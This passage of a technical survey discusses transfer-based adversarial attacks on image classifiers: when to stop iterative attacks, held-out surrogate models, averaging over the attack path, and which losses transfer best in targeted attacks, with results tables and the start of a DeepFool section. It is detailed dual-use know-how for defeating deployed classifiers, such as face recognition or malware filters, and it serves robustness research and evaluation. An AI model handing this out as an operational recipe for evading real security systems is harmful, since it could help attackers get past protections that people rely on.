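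An attacker with one surrogate and no momentum therefore benefits from more steps, as long as the step size doesn't shrink in proportion. With α = ε/T, raising T lowers the transfer rate, at least up to ten steps. With momentum, about ten steps of ε/10 already come close to the best transfer rate, and more steps may lower it. Extra steps may not help with a VGG surrogate, since five large steps without momentum did worse than FGSM on networks of other families.

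The convention of using ten steps thus suits MI-FGSM but puts I-FGSM close to its worst performance. A new method's reported gain over ten-step I-FGSM may partly reflect how much of the budget the baseline left unused. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting the transfer rate against the number of steps for every attack in a comparison, which shows whether an attack stopped too early or ran too long. Researchers can draw that curve because they have access to the target models, but a real attacker has to choose when to stop without it.

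## Deciding when to stop without seeing the target

An attacker who cannot query the target needs a stopping rule that relies only on local measurements. The rule could use the surrogate's predictions or loss, a number of steps fixed in advance, or the predictions of other local models not used to make the example.

### The first success on the surrogate

Once the surrogate misclassifies the image, an attacker who looks only at its predictions has no reason to continue. To measure how much transfer success is lost by stopping there, Suya and colleagues tested the adversarial examples on the target after every step of SMIMI-FGSM, an extension of MI-FGSM. In a targeted attack on DenseNet-201, the surrogate success rate reached 100% almost immediately, while the transfer rate was still low. The transfer rate kept rising, to about 75% at 40 steps, a common setting for targeted attacks, and later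 to about 85%.

An attack's success rates on the surrogate and the target can differ widely even when the two are nearly the same model. Levy, Amit and colleagues (*Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, 2022) trained two ResNet-50 networks on the same ImageNet photographs and ran PGD on one of them with a very small budget of 1/255. The examples fooled the surrogate 98% of the time and the other network about 20%.

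An experiment on MNIST comes closer to stopping at the first success. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) used an attack that follows the surrogate's decision boundary, so its examples lie just inside a wrong class. They tested 100,000 of these examples on 100 networks that differed from the surrogate only in their initial random weights. On average, an example fooled 8% of the networks.

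### The surrogate's loss

The loss keeps changing after the surrogate success rate has reached 100%, so it might seem a better guide. In the targeted experiment of Suya and colleagues, waiting for it to level off would have done no harm apart from wasting time. The transfer rate stopped improving after roughly 500 to 750 seconds, while the surrogate's loss was still falling slightly. (A targeted attack lowers the loss for the chosen class.)

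The same rule would have failed in their untargeted attack on an adversarially trained Inception v3, where the transfer rate peaked at about ten steps but the surrogate's loss kept growing until the end of the run. The researchers therefore advise against using either success or loss on local models to decide when to stop. They tested one attack in two settings, so the peak may come at a different step for other attacks. However, there is a general reason for both results.

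Let J_f be the surrogate's loss and J_g the target's. I-FGSM takes the step d = α · sign(∇J_f). If the step is small and no pixel has reached the edge of the budget, the two losses change by approximately

surrogate: ∇J_f · d = α · Σᵢ |∂J_f/∂xᵢ|

target: ∇J_g · d = α · Σᵢ (∂J_g/∂xᵢ) · sign(∂J_f/∂xᵢ)

The change in the surrogate's loss is a sum of absolute values, so it cannot be negative. For the target's loss, a pixel adds to the change if the two gradients have the same sign there and subtracts from it if they don't. The target's loss therefore rises only while the pixels with matching signs add more than the others subtract.

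The target's sum doesn't depend on the surrogate's decision boundary. Crossing that boundary doesn't use up the directions the two models share, so the transfer rate can keep rising afterward. Later, when mainly surrogate-specific directions remain, the target's sum can turn negative while the surrogate's is still positive, and the surrogate's loss doesn't show this change.

The invented numbers below are the probabilities that each model assigns to the true class of one image as an attack proceeds on a two-class problem. A model is fooled when its probability falls below 50%. The attacker can run the held-out model but doesn't use it to compute the perturbation.

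| Step | Surrogate | Held-out model | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 93% | 94% |
| 2 | 40% | 85% | 88% |
| 5 | 10% | 60% | 65% |
| 10 | 2% | 42% | 45% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 45% | 48% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 55% | 58% |

Stopping at the first success on the surrogate gives the image from step 2, which the target still classifies correctly. The surrogate's loss is still growing at step 50, but by then the target has recovered. The held-out model and the target are both most strongly fooled at step 10.

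### Other measurements on the surrogate

Some researchers have looked for properties of the surrogate that predict transfer better than its loss does. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that the transfer rate correlates strongly with the surrogate's smoothness and with the similarity between its gradients and the target's. An attacker can measure smoothness without access to the target, but not gradient similarity.

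A surrogate's robustness is easy to measure locally, but it seems to predict little about transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and took one model from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate. The correlation between this accuracy and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. With only ten models, correlations of that size can easily arise by chance.

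*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests avoiding surrogates with too many sensitive pixels. A perturbation made on such a surrogate may depend on pixels that the target smooths, cleans or ignores, in which case it loses much of its effect.

All of these quantities describe a model as a whole. They can help an attacker choose a surrogate, but they have the same value at step 10 as at step 100, so they can't show when to stop. Suya and colleagues left it to future research to find a measure that can.

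### A fixed number of steps

Stopping after a fixed number of steps requires no signal during the attack, but someone has to choose the number. *LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) describes this choice in unusual detail. The method continues training a ResNet-50 at a high learning rate, saves 40 versions of its weights along the way, and attacks a different version at each step. The paper compares this with an attack on the original network alone, using I-FGSM with ε = 4/255 and a step size of ε/10 for both.

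The LGV paper chose the number of steps using adversarial examples made from 2,000 ImageNet training images, kept separate from the test images. It plotted the success rate against the number of steps for each of eight targets. With the original network as the surrogate, the rate peaked at around 50 steps on every target. With the LGV surrogate, the rate also peaked at around 50 steps on the ResNet family, but on Inception v1 and v3 it was already falling by then. The paper used 50 steps throughout, which favoured the baseline, the original network, over LGV.

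This procedure guards against choosing a number that suits only the test images. But it still has an advantage over a real attacker, because the curves came from the same eight models that later served as targets. Using one number for all eight limits this advantage, since the number isn't tuned to a particular target. An attacker could follow the same procedure with eight local models in place of the targets.

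A more recent example shows how far the best number can move. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) ran targeted attacks on six commercial models that take both images and text, with 100 image pairs per model. The mean success rates were:

| Steps | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 69.5% |
| 300 | 85.5% |
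| 400 | 82.5% |
| 500 | 84.5% |

The attack did better with 300 steps than with 100 on all six models. The overall one-point difference between 300 and 500 steps is only six attacks out of 600, and its direction varied by model. With 500 steps, the attack did better on two models, equally well on one and worse on three. The choice of 300 was also based on results from the commercial models themselves, which an attacker who can't query them wouldn't have.

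The best number of iterations was about ten for one adversarially trained target, about 50 for I-FGSM on a ResNet-50, and about 300 for these multimodal models. The attacks and budgets also differed, so a number from another paper is only safe to reuse if the attack, step size and kind of target are similar.

### Held-out models

An attacker with several local models can keep some of them out of the attack and use them only for testing, just as a validation set is used to detect when a model has begun to overfit its training data. Testing an image takes little compute because it requires a forward pass but no gradient.

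Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, built a stopping rule this way. They divide the maximum budget ε into K equal parts and proceed as follows:

1. Attack the surrogates with a budget of ε/K.
2. Compute the probability that the held-out model assigns to the true class.
3. If it is below a threshold η, stop and return the image.
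4. Otherwise, raise the budget by ε/K and continue from the current image.

If the probability never falls below η, the method returns the image made with the full budget. At equal average perturbation scores, the rule raised the transfer success rate by up to 16 points over the same attack with a fixed budget. An entry based on the rule won a 2021 competition with 1,559 teams.

The rule chooses the size of the perturbation for each image, not the number of steps, but an attacker could apply the same test after every few steps. The threshold also requires the attack to do more than barely fool the held-out model, because barely fooling one model, whether held-out or surrogate, is weak evidence that the attack will fool another.

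Levy and colleagues used held-out models to rank finished examples. Their score for an image x′ with true class y is

S(x′) = (1/m) · Σⱼ (1 − pⱼ(y | x′)),

where pⱼ is the probability given by the j-th of m held-out models. Simply counting how many models the image fools would be cruder. With three models there are only four possible counts, so many examples would tie.

Choosing images by their score greatly raised the transfer rate. For PGD attacks from DenseNet-121 to a vision transformer on ImageNet, the rate was 21.5% over all images and 97.1% among the 5% with the highest scores. This helps an attacker who can choose the input, such as one with many malware files who needs only one to get through.

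Deciding when to stop is a different task because the image is fixed and only the perturbation can vary. Here, the researchers ran PGD 27 times on each image, with random starting points, 10 to 20 steps and varying step sizes, and kept the perturbation with the highest score. In many cases, this improved the transfer rate only modestly. Even part of that gain may have come from favoring runs that could move further. The ImageNet budget was 4/255, but the total distance the steps could cover ranged from 1/255 to 6/255, so some runs may have left budget unused.

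Katzir and Elovici offer a reason why choosing the image helps more than choosing the perturbation. They made 100 perturbations of each MNIST image and measured the share of target networks each one fooled. The standard deviation of this share was 0.18 over all examples but averaged only 0.02 among perturbations of the same image. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.45 and 0.19. Some images transfer easily and others hardly at all. However, their perturbations all lay close to the surrogate's boundary, and a longer attack might have produced larger differences between them.

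### What held-out models can miss

Katzir and Elovici concluded that predicting whether a particular example will fool a particular target is practically impossible. In one test, they tried the MNIST examples on 100 random forests, which are classifiers built from many decision trees. The examples fooled the forests 74% of the time on average, compared with 8% for the neural networks. The correlation between an example's success on the networks and on the forests was only 0.24, so an attacker who had ranked the examples on the networks would have learned little about which ones would fool the forests.

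They also made matching sets of CIFAR-10 examples on two surrogates that differed only in their initial weights. The outcomes on the targets agreed 80% of the time for untargeted transfer, but mostly because both examples failed. Without the examples that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27% for untargeted transfer and 14% for targeted transfer.

These results seem to contradict those of Levy and colleagues because the two papers set different standards. Levy and colleagues wanted the top-ranked examples to succeed more often than average. Katzir and Elovici considered an attacker, such as someone trying to pass an airport's face recognition, for whom even a 20% chance of failure is too high. A held-out model can improve the odds without making success certain enough for that attacker. The papers also used different examples, which matters because small differences between models most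 affect examples near the boundary.

How well held-out models work depends on whether they resemble the target in ways that affect transfer. Ordinary networks would probably not have revealed the early peak that Suya and colleagues saw on an adversarially trained target. The choice of held-out model also matters among ordinary networks. *NAT* (2025) trained many perturbation generators, each aimed at one neuron of the surrogate, and ranked them by their transfer to a held-out DenseNet-121. One generator was best on 23 of 41 targets, which suggests that the rankings are similar across many models. But in cross-domain tests, using ResNet-152 as the held-out model improved the average result on nine targets by 9.5%.

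Someone testing their own model can measure how closely a surrogate resembles it instead of guessing. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends using more than two surrogates, with at least one similar to the tested model and at least one dissimilar. It measures similarity by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the internal representations of two networks. An attacker can't compute CKA for an unknown target, but can choose held-out models from different families and look for a stopping point that works well for most of them.

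Attacking several networks together usually improves transfer, but the attack can't use the gradients of a model held out for testing. The more candidates an attacker compares on the same few held-out models, the more the best score will depend on peculiarities of those models, and the more it will overstate that candidate's chances against the target.

### Averaging over the attack's path

All these rules select a single image from the attack's path. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024) average several images instead. They start from a finished targeted example and fine-tune it for ten steps, strengthening the internal features that the surrogate associates with the chosen class and weakening those of the original class. They found that the image tends to circle the edge of a flat region of the loss. An average of the images from these steps should lie closer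 to the middle, where a small difference between surrogate and target weakens the attack less.

If x₀, …, x_{N−1} are the images along the path, the average is

x̄ = Σᵢ γ^(N−1−i) · xᵢ / Σᵢ γ^(N−1−i).

A decay factor γ below 1 gives later images more weight. Setting γ = 1 gives a plain average, and γ = 0 keeps only the last image. (The printed formula omits the division by the total weight, which keeps the result on the scale of an image.) With the paper's value of 0.8 and ten images, the last image gets 22% of the weight and the first gets 3%. The average always stays within an L∞ budget, because if each image's value for a pixel is within ε of the original, so is their average.

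The table shows targeted transfer rates with ε = 16. ILA and FFT are earlier fine-tuning methods that keep only the end point. The logit loss raises the chosen class's logit.

| Surrogate and target | Loss in the initial attack | No fine-tuning | ILA | FFT | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 30.5% | 41.1% | 49.3% | 60.2% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | Logit | 61.9% | 63.6% | 64.1% | 69.3% |
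| DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 11.3% | 27.6% | 34.8% | 50.3% |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | Logit | 37.1% | 49.7% | 49.3% | 53.2% |
| Inception v3 to ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 1.8% | 2.5% | 4.7% | 7.1% |
| Inception v3 to ResNet-50 | Logit | 2.4% | 4.7% | 6.3% | 9.0% |

Across five initial attacks and twelve pairs of models, averaging beat the FFT end point in 57 of 60 comparisons. The initial attack ran for 200 steps when no fine-tuning followed and for 160 when it did, so extra computation doesn't explain the advantage over no fine-tuning. Averaging may account for only part of the gain over FFT, because Zeng and colleagues also changed how the method measures the importance of features, by masking patches instead of single pixels and smoothing the result.

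Averaging makes the exact stopping point less critical, because adding or removing one image changes the average only a little. The attacker still has to decide when to start averaging. Early images that transfer badly would pull the average towards them, so Zeng and colleagues ran five steps of fine-tuning before including any.

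## Loss functions and targeted attacks

The loss sets the direction of every step, and in a targeted attack it largely determines whether steps after roughly the first twenty help. When Zeng and colleagues ran targeted attacks from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, the attacks transferred about twice as often with the logit loss as with cross-entropy, before any fine-tuning.

### How the cross-entropy gradient shrinks

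The softmax function turns the logits zᵢ, one for each class i, into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In a targeted attack with chosen class t, the attacker minimises the cross-entropy for that class,

L = −log pₜ = −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Its derivatives with respect to the logits are

∂L/∂zₜ = pₜ − 1, and ∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ for every other class i.

The attack moves against this gradient, raising the chosen class's logit and lowering the others, especially those of classes with a high probability. Since the other classes' probabilities add up to 1 − pₜ, the absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to 2(1 − pₜ), which approaches zero as pₜ approaches 1.

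With only two classes, pₜ depends on the difference between the chosen class's logit, zₜ, and the other class's logit. The table shows the size of the loss's derivative with respect to zₜ. The logit loss is L = −zₜ, so its derivative is always −1.

| Lead in logits | Probability of the chosen class | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, logits divided by 5 | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
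| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 0.046 | 1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 0.024 | 1 |
| 20 | 99.9999998% | 0.000000002 | 0.0036 | 1 |

An untargeted attack has the opposite pattern. It maximises −log p, where p is the surrogate's probability for the true class, and the absolute entries of that gradient add up to 2(1 − p). The gradient is small only at the start, when p is close to 1, and grows as the attack pushes p towards 0.

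In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) attribute the poor results of cross-entropy in long targeted attacks to its shrinking gradient. That can't be the whole explanation, because I-FGSM uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. As Zhang and colleagues point out, multiplying the whole gradient by a positive number doesn't change the update.

Gradient size does matter if the attacker adds up raw gradients. MI-FGSM first divides each gradient by its L1 norm, but the algorithm printed in *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) omits this step. If a pixel's early gradients add up to 0.5 and each later one is −0.0001, the total after 200 more steps is 0.48, so the pixel still moves in its original direction. Rounding can also do harm, because when the chosen logit leads by 20, single-precision arithmetic rounds pₜ to exactly 1 and the part of the gradient that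 raises that logit disappears.

*Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tracked 50 targeted examples on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the target class's lead in the logits rose quickly in the first few steps and then stopped growing, whereas with the logit loss it kept growing.

### Where each loss pushes the logits

Losses also differ in which wrong classes they favour. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an untargeted attack on a three-class model. The true class is A, the logits are 1, 0.2 and −1.2, and the probabilities are 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. The attack moves the logits in these directions (the row for the logit loss follows from its formula and is not in their example):

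| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.36 | +0.29 | +0.07 |
| Margin loss | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy towards the least likely class | −0.64 | −0.29 | +0.93 |
| Logit loss | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative cross-entropy | −0.67 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

The margin loss, from the C&W attack, is the highest wrong logit minus the true class's logit. Maximising it moves the image by the most direct route across the nearest decision boundary, the one between the true class and the most likely wrong class. Maximising cross-entropy mostly does the same, because that wrong class has most of the remaining probability. Zhang and colleagues argue that both losses favour fooling the model quickly over moving the image far from its true class.

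Their alternative, relative cross-entropy, subtracts the average cross-entropy over all K classes. The term log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) is the same for every class, so it cancels, leaving

L = −z_y + (1/K) Σₖ zₖ,

where y is the true class. This is the logit loss plus the average logit. Zhang and colleagues also found that the logits of trained networks add up to almost exactly zero. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet the sum averaged 0.01, while the absolute values added up to about 1,830. If the sum is always zero, relative cross-entropy and the logit loss are the same loss, so experiments with one are good evidence about the other.

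Cross-entropy lies between the margin loss and relative cross-entropy, and the attacker can move it towards either by dividing all logits by a temperature τ before the softmax. If the direction is scaled so that A's entry is −1, the entries for B and C in the example are 0.999 and 0.001 at τ = 0.2, 0.80 and 0.20 at τ = 1, and 0.57 and 0.43 at τ = 5. The entries approach the margin loss's 1 and 0 as τ goes to zero, and relative cross-entropy's 0.5 and 0.5 as τ grows.

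### The rank of the class

Zhang and colleagues compare attacks that all fool the model by using the interest class rank, the class ranking from their step-size experiments. In an untargeted attack, it is the true class's position, and a higher number means a stronger attack. In a targeted attack, it is the chosen class's position, and the best possible rank is 1.

The following untargeted examples were made on ResNet-50 to attack DenseNet-121. The attack took 20 steps of 4/255 with ε = 16/255, and used momentum and two input transformations, described below.

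| Loss | Surrogate success | Average rank on surrogate | Transfer rate | Average rank on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin loss | 100% | 427 | 98.1% | 78 |
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 807 | 99.3% | 221 |
| Relative cross-entropy | 100% | 1,000 | 99.2% | 483 |

The three attacks have equal success rates on the surrogate and are within about a point of each other on the target. The ranks differ by a factor of six on the target and come in the same order on both models, so by this measure the attack that is stronger on the surrogate is also stronger on the target.

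The true class's rank matters when a system returns more than one label. Google Cloud Vision, an image-recognition service, lists up to ten, so a true class that has only dropped to second place can still appear. An example that pushes the true class lower can also withstand more disturbance before that class returns to the top. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise to examples made without momentum or transformations, the true class's average rank on the surrogate moved back up to 33 for the margin loss, 71 for cross-entropy and 201 for relative cross-entropy.

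Relative cross-entropy starts more slowly than cross-entropy because it does not account for which boundary is nearest. Cross-entropy was ahead in the early steps on both the surrogate and DenseNet-121, so an attacker who runs a few untargeted steps and only needs a wrong top label has little reason to replace it.

### Targeted attacks with hundreds of steps

Before 2020, researchers widely believed that simple iterative attacks could not achieve targeted transfer. Some therefore trained an extra classifier or image generator for each chosen class. Zhao and colleagues noticed that earlier tests had typically stopped at 20 steps or fewer, a habit carried over from untargeted attacks. They ran the attacks for up to 300 steps.

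They used 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, ε = 16 and steps of 2. Every attack combined momentum with two ways of making the gradient less specific to the surrogate. Diverse inputs (DI) randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation. Translation invariance (TI) smooths the gradient, which approximates averaging it over shifted copies of the image. The targeted transfer rates were:

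| Surrogate and target | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | Logit | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
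| ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | Logit | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |
| VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | Logit | 3.6% | 11.7% | 13.2% |

When attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, cross-entropy and the logit loss differed by 2.4 points at 20 steps and by 30 points at 300. The extra 280 steps added 16 points with cross-entropy and 43 with the logit loss. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the extra steps added nothing with cross-entropy.

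The later steps mainly rearrange the perturbation, so unused budget doesn't explain these gains. Twenty steps of 2 add up to 40, which is two and a half times the budget, so most pixels could have reached the limit and reversed well before step 20. In untargeted momentum attacks, such rearranging either didn't help or did harm after about ten steps.

More steps alone are not enough. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, adding only momentum or only TI barely improved the poor targeted results, while adding only DI improved them substantially. They suggest that DI helps because its random settings change at every step, making the gradient towards the chosen class less specific to one network.

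Zhang and colleagues' targeted results separate the effect of the loss from that of the transformations. All these attacks were computed on ResNet-50 with 200 steps of size 4/255, then tested on DenseNet-121. "Po+Trip" is an earlier loss designed to keep the gradient from shrinking.

| Attack | Loss | Surrogate success | Transfer rate | Average rank of chosen class on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
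| I-FGSM | Cross-entropy | 92.4% | 0.5% | 321 |
| I-FGSM | Po+Trip | 100% | 1.6% | 236 |
| I-FGSM | Relative cross-entropy | 98.3% | 3.9% | 161 |
| With momentum, DI and TI | Cross-entropy | 100% | 38.2% | 22 |
| With momentum, DI and TI | Po+Trip | 100% | 55.3% | 14 |
| With momentum, DI and TI | Relative cross-entropy | 98.9% | 70.2% | 4.5 |

Plain I-FGSM with cross-entropy almost always failed, even with 200 steps. The target class ranked around 321st on average, not very far from the 500th expected for a random class. Momentum and the transformations raised the transfer rate to 38.2%, and changing the loss then nearly doubled it. The average rank of 4.5 suggests that many of the remaining failures were near misses, which the success rate alone would not show.

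The best attack in this table looks slightly worse than cross-entropy on the surrogate, with 98.9% success against 100%. Rank doesn't distinguish them either, since it is almost 1 for both. For targeted attacks, the useful sign of strength on the surrogate is how far the target class's logit exceeds the others.

### When the choice of loss matters less

Comparing losses after only a few steps can also rank them wrongly. Zhao and colleagues attacked several networks together and tested the examples on a network similar to some of them. After 20 steps, Po+Trip averaged 56.8% success and cross-entropy 51.6%. After 100 steps, cross-entropy led Po+Trip 87.7% to 84.4%, and the logit loss was barely higher at 88.1%. Cross-entropy can apparently keep improving over many steps despite its shrinking gradient when the surrogates resemble the target.

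Which loss transfers better also depends on how plausible the target class is. When the target was the surrogate's second choice for the original image, cross-entropy had a higher success rate than the logit loss (89.9% against 83.8%). When it was the least likely class, the logit loss did better (52.8% against 25.1%). Weng and colleagues repeated this test and got almost the same rates for the logit loss, but only 77.4% and 7.0% for cross-entropy. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear. In both papers, cross-entropy's success rate falls much more than the logit loss's as the target becomes less plausible.

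Zhao and colleagues also sent Google Cloud Vision 100 adversarial images made in 300 steps on an ensemble of four networks. The target class appeared among the returned labels for 18 images with the logit loss and 7 with cross-entropy. The true class disappeared from the labels for 51 images with either loss, so the logit loss helped only when the attacker wanted a particular label.

With enough steps, the simple logit attack was also competitive with a method that trains a generator for each chosen class. In transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the generator had a success rate of 79.6%, compared with 75.9% for the logit attack. When both methods used four ResNets, the logit attack reached 99.4% and the generator 92.9%.

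### Between cross-entropy and the logit loss

The logit loss raises the target class's logit without explicitly lowering the others. Weng and colleagues found that the other top logits also rose during long attacks. They tested whether using a temperature could keep the target's margin growing while still pushing the other logits down. The attack used momentum, DI and TI, with a step size of 2 and ε = 16.

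| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, 20 steps | Same, 100 steps | Same, 300 steps | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, τ = 0.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| Cross-entropy, τ = 1 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 42.7% | 0.3% |
| Cross-entropy, τ = 2 | 34.2% | 62.8% | 67.7% | 1.6% |
| Cross-entropy, τ = 5 | 33.3% | 69.9% | 77.8% | 7.8% |
| Cross-entropy, τ = 20 | 30.4% | 65.6% | 74.3% | 13.8% |
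| Logit loss | 31.4% | 64.0% | 71.8% | 13.9% |

On ResNet-50, dividing the logits by a temperature of 5 beat both ordinary cross-entropy and the logit loss. VGG-16 needed a much higher temperature. An attacker can't choose the best temperature by looking at the target, so the logit loss, which has nothing to tune, is a reasonable default even though it isn't always the best.

Zhao and colleagues found that the margin loss did consistently worse than the logit loss in targeted attacks and, early on, worse than cross-entropy. They suggest that suppressing the other classes interferes with raising the target class's logit as high as possible.

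The logit loss is hard to combine with other objectives because it is unbounded. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) introduced *self-universality* attacks, which add a reward for similar internal features in the whole image and a crop of it. This reward helped less when combined with the logit loss. The paper's explanation is that the logit term keeps growing and outweighs the similarity score, which is bounded.

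### Why a chosen class takes longer

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any of the 999 other ImageNet classes, so it only has to remove the evidence for the true class. A targeted attack has to create evidence for one particular class, and other models must also recognise that evidence. When Zhao and colleagues removed the perturbation budget and started from random noise, the resulting images contained patterns resembling the target class. They concluded that targeted transfer relies on meaningful features that different models learn, whereas untargeted transfer can succeed without them.

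Models may also rely on different parts of an image when scoring the chosen class. Using VGG-16 as the surrogate, Zeng and colleagues compared the image regions that most influenced each model's score for that class. On average, VGG-16's region covered 38% of ResNet-50's and 25% of Inception v3's. They note that regions for the true class tend to overlap more between models.

To fix this, they make the perturbation work in many parts of the image. At each step, the attack divides the image into 16 blocks, picks nine at random and computes the targeted loss on each of them as well as on the whole image. Coverage rose to 65% for ResNet-50 and 50% for Inception v3. The average transfer rate from VGG-16 to four targets rose from 0.2% to 10.2% with cross-entropy and from 7.7% to 15.2% with the logit loss.

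Both versions ran for 200 steps, but the new one processes ten images per step instead of one, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain would remain with equal compute. More steps on the whole image had not fixed the failure, though, since the cross-entropy baseline was still at 0.2% after 200 steps.

### Targeted attacks in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 300 steps instead of ten, with the same budget, step size and surrogate as in their untargeted tests. The table shows a selection of the results, and the averages again exclude the surrogate. One of the five defences, HGD, is a network that removes noise from the image before classification. It has its own column because its results differ so much from those of the other defences.

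| Attack | Surrogate success | Average of 7 undefended targets | HGD | Range over the other 4 defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Po+Trip | 100% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 0–0.1% |
| Logit | 57.2% | 14.6% | 32.6% | 0–0.1% |
| Clean feature mixup | 99.1% | 47.6% | 54.2% | 0–0.8% |
| Everywhere | 99.8% | 54.0% | 56.3% | 0–2.1% |
| L2T | 100% | 77.6% | 86.8% | 0–2.9% |
| OPS | 84.4% | 23.7% | 70.0% | 36.3–48.8% |

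Clean feature mixup blends the internal features of other images into the surrogate's computation. L2T and OPS are input-transformation attacks developed for untargeted use. L2T learns which transformations to combine at each step, and OPS adds random perturbations to transformed inputs. Wang and colleagues call Everywhere the best input-transformation attack, but in their results L2T beats it on all seven undefended targets.

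Most targeted attacks still failed against the defences after 300 steps. Apart from OPS, and an ensemble attack that reached 18.1% on one image-cleaning method, no targeted attack in the benchmark succeeded more than 3.5% of the time against any of the four defences in the last column. Similarly, Weng and colleagues' 300-step attacks from ResNet-50 succeeded at most 1.7% of the time on two adversarially trained networks, but up to 93.3% of the time on DenseNet-121.

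These near-zero rates are easier to interpret than the untargeted rates of about 40% on the adversarially trained model, because a model's ordinary mistakes rarely match the chosen class. For the same reason, ordinary mistakes are unlikely to explain OPS's 45.2% on that model, so the other attacks' failures don't prove the model is safe from targeted transfer.

The logit attack did much worse in this benchmark than in 2020. It fooled its own surrogate only 57.2% of the time, and its transfer rate to VGG-16 was 22.8%, down from 62.7%. Part of the drop may come from the newer ResNet weights that Wang and colleagues recommend, which were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust than the old ones. The benchmark doesn't report plain cross-entropy separately for targeted attacks, so it doesn't show whether the logit loss still has its earlier advantage.

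### Ten steps or three hundred

*Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) reports that untargeted attacks converge in about ten steps and targeted ones in about 300. Ten steps are defensible for an untargeted attack with momentum if the measure is whether the top label is wrong. Such an attack has usually used up its perturbation budget by then, its cross-entropy gradient doesn't fade as it succeeds, and it can end in any wrong class. Ten steps are harder to justify for plain I-FGSM, which may still have unused budget, or when the measure is how far the true class falls in the ranking.

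Ten steps is a poor default for targeted attacks. At 20 steps, the logit attack from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 had reached only 40% of its eventual transfer rate, and the better loss performed about the same as the worse one. Most of the gain came by step 100, so 300 steps is a cautious setting rather than a required minimum. An evaluator who raises the step count should also use input transformations and a loss that keeps increasing the chosen class's lead over the others. Without them, a long targeted attack can fail almost as often as a short one and make the target model look safer than it is.

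## Attacks that seek the smallest perturbation

Nearly all the attacks compared so far fix a perturbation budget and raise the surrogate's loss as far as that budget allows. Another family of attacks looks for the nearest image that the surrogate misclassifies:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to f(x′) ≠ y.

This search does not reward going past the surrogate's decision boundary. It can measure very accurately how small a perturbation fools a model that the researcher can inspect, yet produce examples that almost never fool another model. An attacker can use a fixed-budget attack the same way by trying many values of ε and keeping the smallest one that works.

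### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wanted to measure efficiently how small a perturbation can fool a deep network. Their method starts from a linear classifier, whose boundaries are flat, so the shortest route to a boundary is perpendicular to it. If zₗ(x) is the logit of class ℓ, the distance from the image to the boundary between its true class y and class ℓ is

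dₗ = |zₗ(x) − z_y(x)| / ‖∇zₗ(x) − ∇z_y(x)‖₂.

DeepFool computes this distance for the wrong classes, picks the class with the smallest one, and moves the image there in a single step:

x ← x + (|zₗ(x) − z_y(x)| / ‖w‖₂²) · w, where w = ∇zₗ(x) − ∇z_y(x).

Real networks are nonlinear, so a step may leave the image short of the boundary. The attack then recomputes the gradients and takes another step, repeating until the network's label for the image changes, as *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes.

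Suppose class B's logit is 2 below the true class's and class C's is 3 below, and the gradient differences have lengths 4 and 10. The boundaries are then 2/4 = 0.5 and 3/10 = 0.3 away, so DeepFool steps toward C, although B has the higher logit. If C's logit is still 0.4 below the true class's after the step and the gradient difference now has length 8, the next step has length 0.4/8 = 0.05.

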